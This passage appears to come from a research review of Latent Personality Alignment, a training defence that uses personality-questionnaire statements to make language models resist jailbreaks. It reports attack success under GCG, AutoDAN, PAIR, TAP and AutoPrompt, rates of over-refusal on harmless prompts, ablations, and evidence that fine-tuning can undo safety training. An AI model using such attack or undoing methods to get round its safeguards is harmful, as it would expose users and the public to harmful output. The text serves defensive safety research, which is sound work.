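Here f turns the text x into activations, g turns the activations into an answer, and θ is the weights being trained. The loss ℓ is large when the model is unlikely to give the desired answer y. The inner step finds the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that makes y least likely. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still gives y despite the disturbance.

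Standard LAT does this with harmful requests and refusals. The version Merzouk and colleagues used for comparison needs 4,947 harmful prompts, plus 165,297 harmless ones to repair the damage to the model's other abilities.

Merzouk and colleagues' own method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), replaces all of these with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people" or "I shirk my duties". Each describes someone low in agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, and none mentions a harmful request. The model should never agree with the statements, and the disturbance pushes it towards agreeing. They hypothesize that a model represents good character and the avoidance of harm in overlapping ways, so making one robust also protects the other.

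They applied the disturbance to the model's input layer and four later layers, and trained only a LoRA adapter. Each training step had 16 rounds of searching for a disturbance, then 4 updates to the adapter. For Qwen3-8B, 30 steps were enough, which took a few minutes on one GPU.

### Near-zero attack success

After LPA, Qwen3-8B almost never gave harmful answers to HarmBench's requests, either when they were asked plainly or when any of five attacks was used. GCG and AutoPrompt search for effective strings, PAIR and TAP use another language model to write and revise prompts, and AutoDAN builds on jailbreak templates. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness stayed close to the original model's. Because several of these attacks do not depend on the model taking on a character, the result covers a wider range of attacks than the tests of activation capping.

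On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LPA was about as effective as standard LAT against the jailbreaks but less effective on plain requests. Merzouk and colleagues also applied LPA for only 8 steps to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has much weaker safeguards. The table shows how often Mistral gave harmful answers.

| | Plain requests | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 81% | 74% | 73% | 68% |
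| After LPA | 33% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 17% |

The original Mistral answered most harmful requests without any attack, so its high rates under attack are weak evidence of jailbreak susceptibility. After LPA, every attack succeeded less often than simply asking. A calmer, kinder character does not obviously explain why a model would answer a third of plain harmful requests but almost none that come with a nonsensical string. The training may have made the model reject unusual text or write something useless in response. Both would count as safe, because the measure records only harmful answers.

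A model that refused everything would also score perfectly, so Merzouk and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look alarming. The original model refused 53% of them, the LPA model 66% and the standard LAT model 99%. LPA therefore did not cause blanket refusal, but it reduced the share of these prompts that the model answered by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%.

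### A steadier character or a habit of disagreeing?

In training, every statement gets the same negative reply, so the model might have learned to disagree with anything that sounds bad, without becoming more agreeable or conscientious. Its mathematics scores and its answers to many alarming but harmless prompts rule out a habit of disagreeing with everything, but not a more selective habit, which would look much like ordinary refusal.

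The system prompt used in training could have produced such a habit, because it told the model that it could decline questions that conflicted with its values and supplied a sentence for doing so. When Merzouk and colleagues removed this permission and trained the model again, it gave harmful answers to only 4% of plain requests, so the protection did not come from copying that sentence.

In another variant, the researchers used only positive statements, such as "I love to help others", so the model practised agreeing and never disagreeing. Its rate of harmful answers was still similarly low, though it lost more of its general ability. Practice at disagreeing therefore cannot fully explain the low rate.

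But the same experiments also count against the idea that good character made the models safer. In the inverted variant, the model learned to agree that it insults people and to deny that it loves to help others. Its rate of harmful answers also fell to a low level, when it should have risen if a kind, careful persona protects a model. Rates also fell to a low level in models trained on randomly shuffled answers and in models trained on traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests and sociability.

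These variants severely damaged general ability, and a damaged model may be unable to write a useful harmful answer whatever its character. The version with only negative statements scored at least 19% better than any other on a short test of general knowledge, when each variant was measured at the point where it gave harmful answers to no more than 5% of plain requests. The content of the statements therefore seems to matter more for how much general ability a model loses than for whether it can reach that level of protection.

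Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of character. The inverted and shuffled variants included both positive and negative statements, while the main version used only negative ones. Correctly labelled training on both kinds also harmed general ability, so part of the damage in the inverted variant probably came from the mixture rather than from learning a bad character. A more informative test would use the same disturbances to train one model to reject negative descriptions of itself and another to reject factual errors, such as the claim that Paris is in Spain. If both became equally resistant to jailbreaks, personality would explain little of that resistance.

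Merzouk and colleagues present their explanation of why negative statements work best as an interpretation. They suggest comparing LPA's trained direction with a refusal direction, which would help show whether the method indirectly trains refusal. They also report no measure of the model's persona after training. Judge-scored answers to open questions would show whether the model had become more agreeable or conscientious outside the questionnaire.

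Another method achieves similar protection without statements about personality. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that training a model to keep its activations consistent reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates on Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 0%, and that of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning from 100% to 0%. The method was less effective on some other models, including Gemma-4-E4B-it, where the trained attacker still succeeded 33% of the time. Because training on activations can produce near-zero attack success on Qwen3-8B in other ways, that result is not strong evidence that a steadier character was responsible.

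That trained attacker would also be a harder test for LPA. Merzouk and colleagues ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly against the defended models, so the attacks could adapt to them, but did not design an attack that targets the personality training.

### Would the protection survive fine-tuning?

Merzouk and colleagues applied LPA to the developers' ordinary chat models and did not fine-tune the protected models on anything else afterwards. They therefore did not test whether the defence survives later fine-tuning, which is when a persona shift would normally occur. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ten conversations about an obedient identity overcame much of the models' safety training, so a defence learned from 66 statements might also be easy to undo. But LPA disturbs the model's activations during training, which might make the new behaviour harder to undo than behaviour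 learned through ordinary safety training.

Developers apply preventative steering during fine-tuning, but they have to target a trait they expect the data to teach. The experiments by Grant and colleagues and Tang and colleagues do not test whether the protection lasts if someone later trains the model on new data without the vector. SaRFT, which restricts how far a role-playing model can move on risky examples, has the same limitation.

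Activation capping could stay in place after later fine-tuning, because it acts while the model runs. But its axis and threshold would come from the original model and might no longer fit the fine-tuned one. Aneja and colleagues found that trait directions keep much the same arrangement after harmful fine-tuning, which gives some reason to think the axis would still work. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the cap, so this defence is most useful to a company that controls how its model runs.

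A direct test would be to fine-tune protected and unprotected copies of one model on the same data, then measure their persona, direct compliance and attack success. Fine-tuning on Alpaca would show whether the protection survives ordinary training that often weakens refusals, while Su and colleagues' evil answers would show whether it survives training meant to change the model's character. If the protected copy kept its persona but became as easy to jailbreak as the unprotected one, then holding the persona steady would not be enough to prevent jailbreaks.
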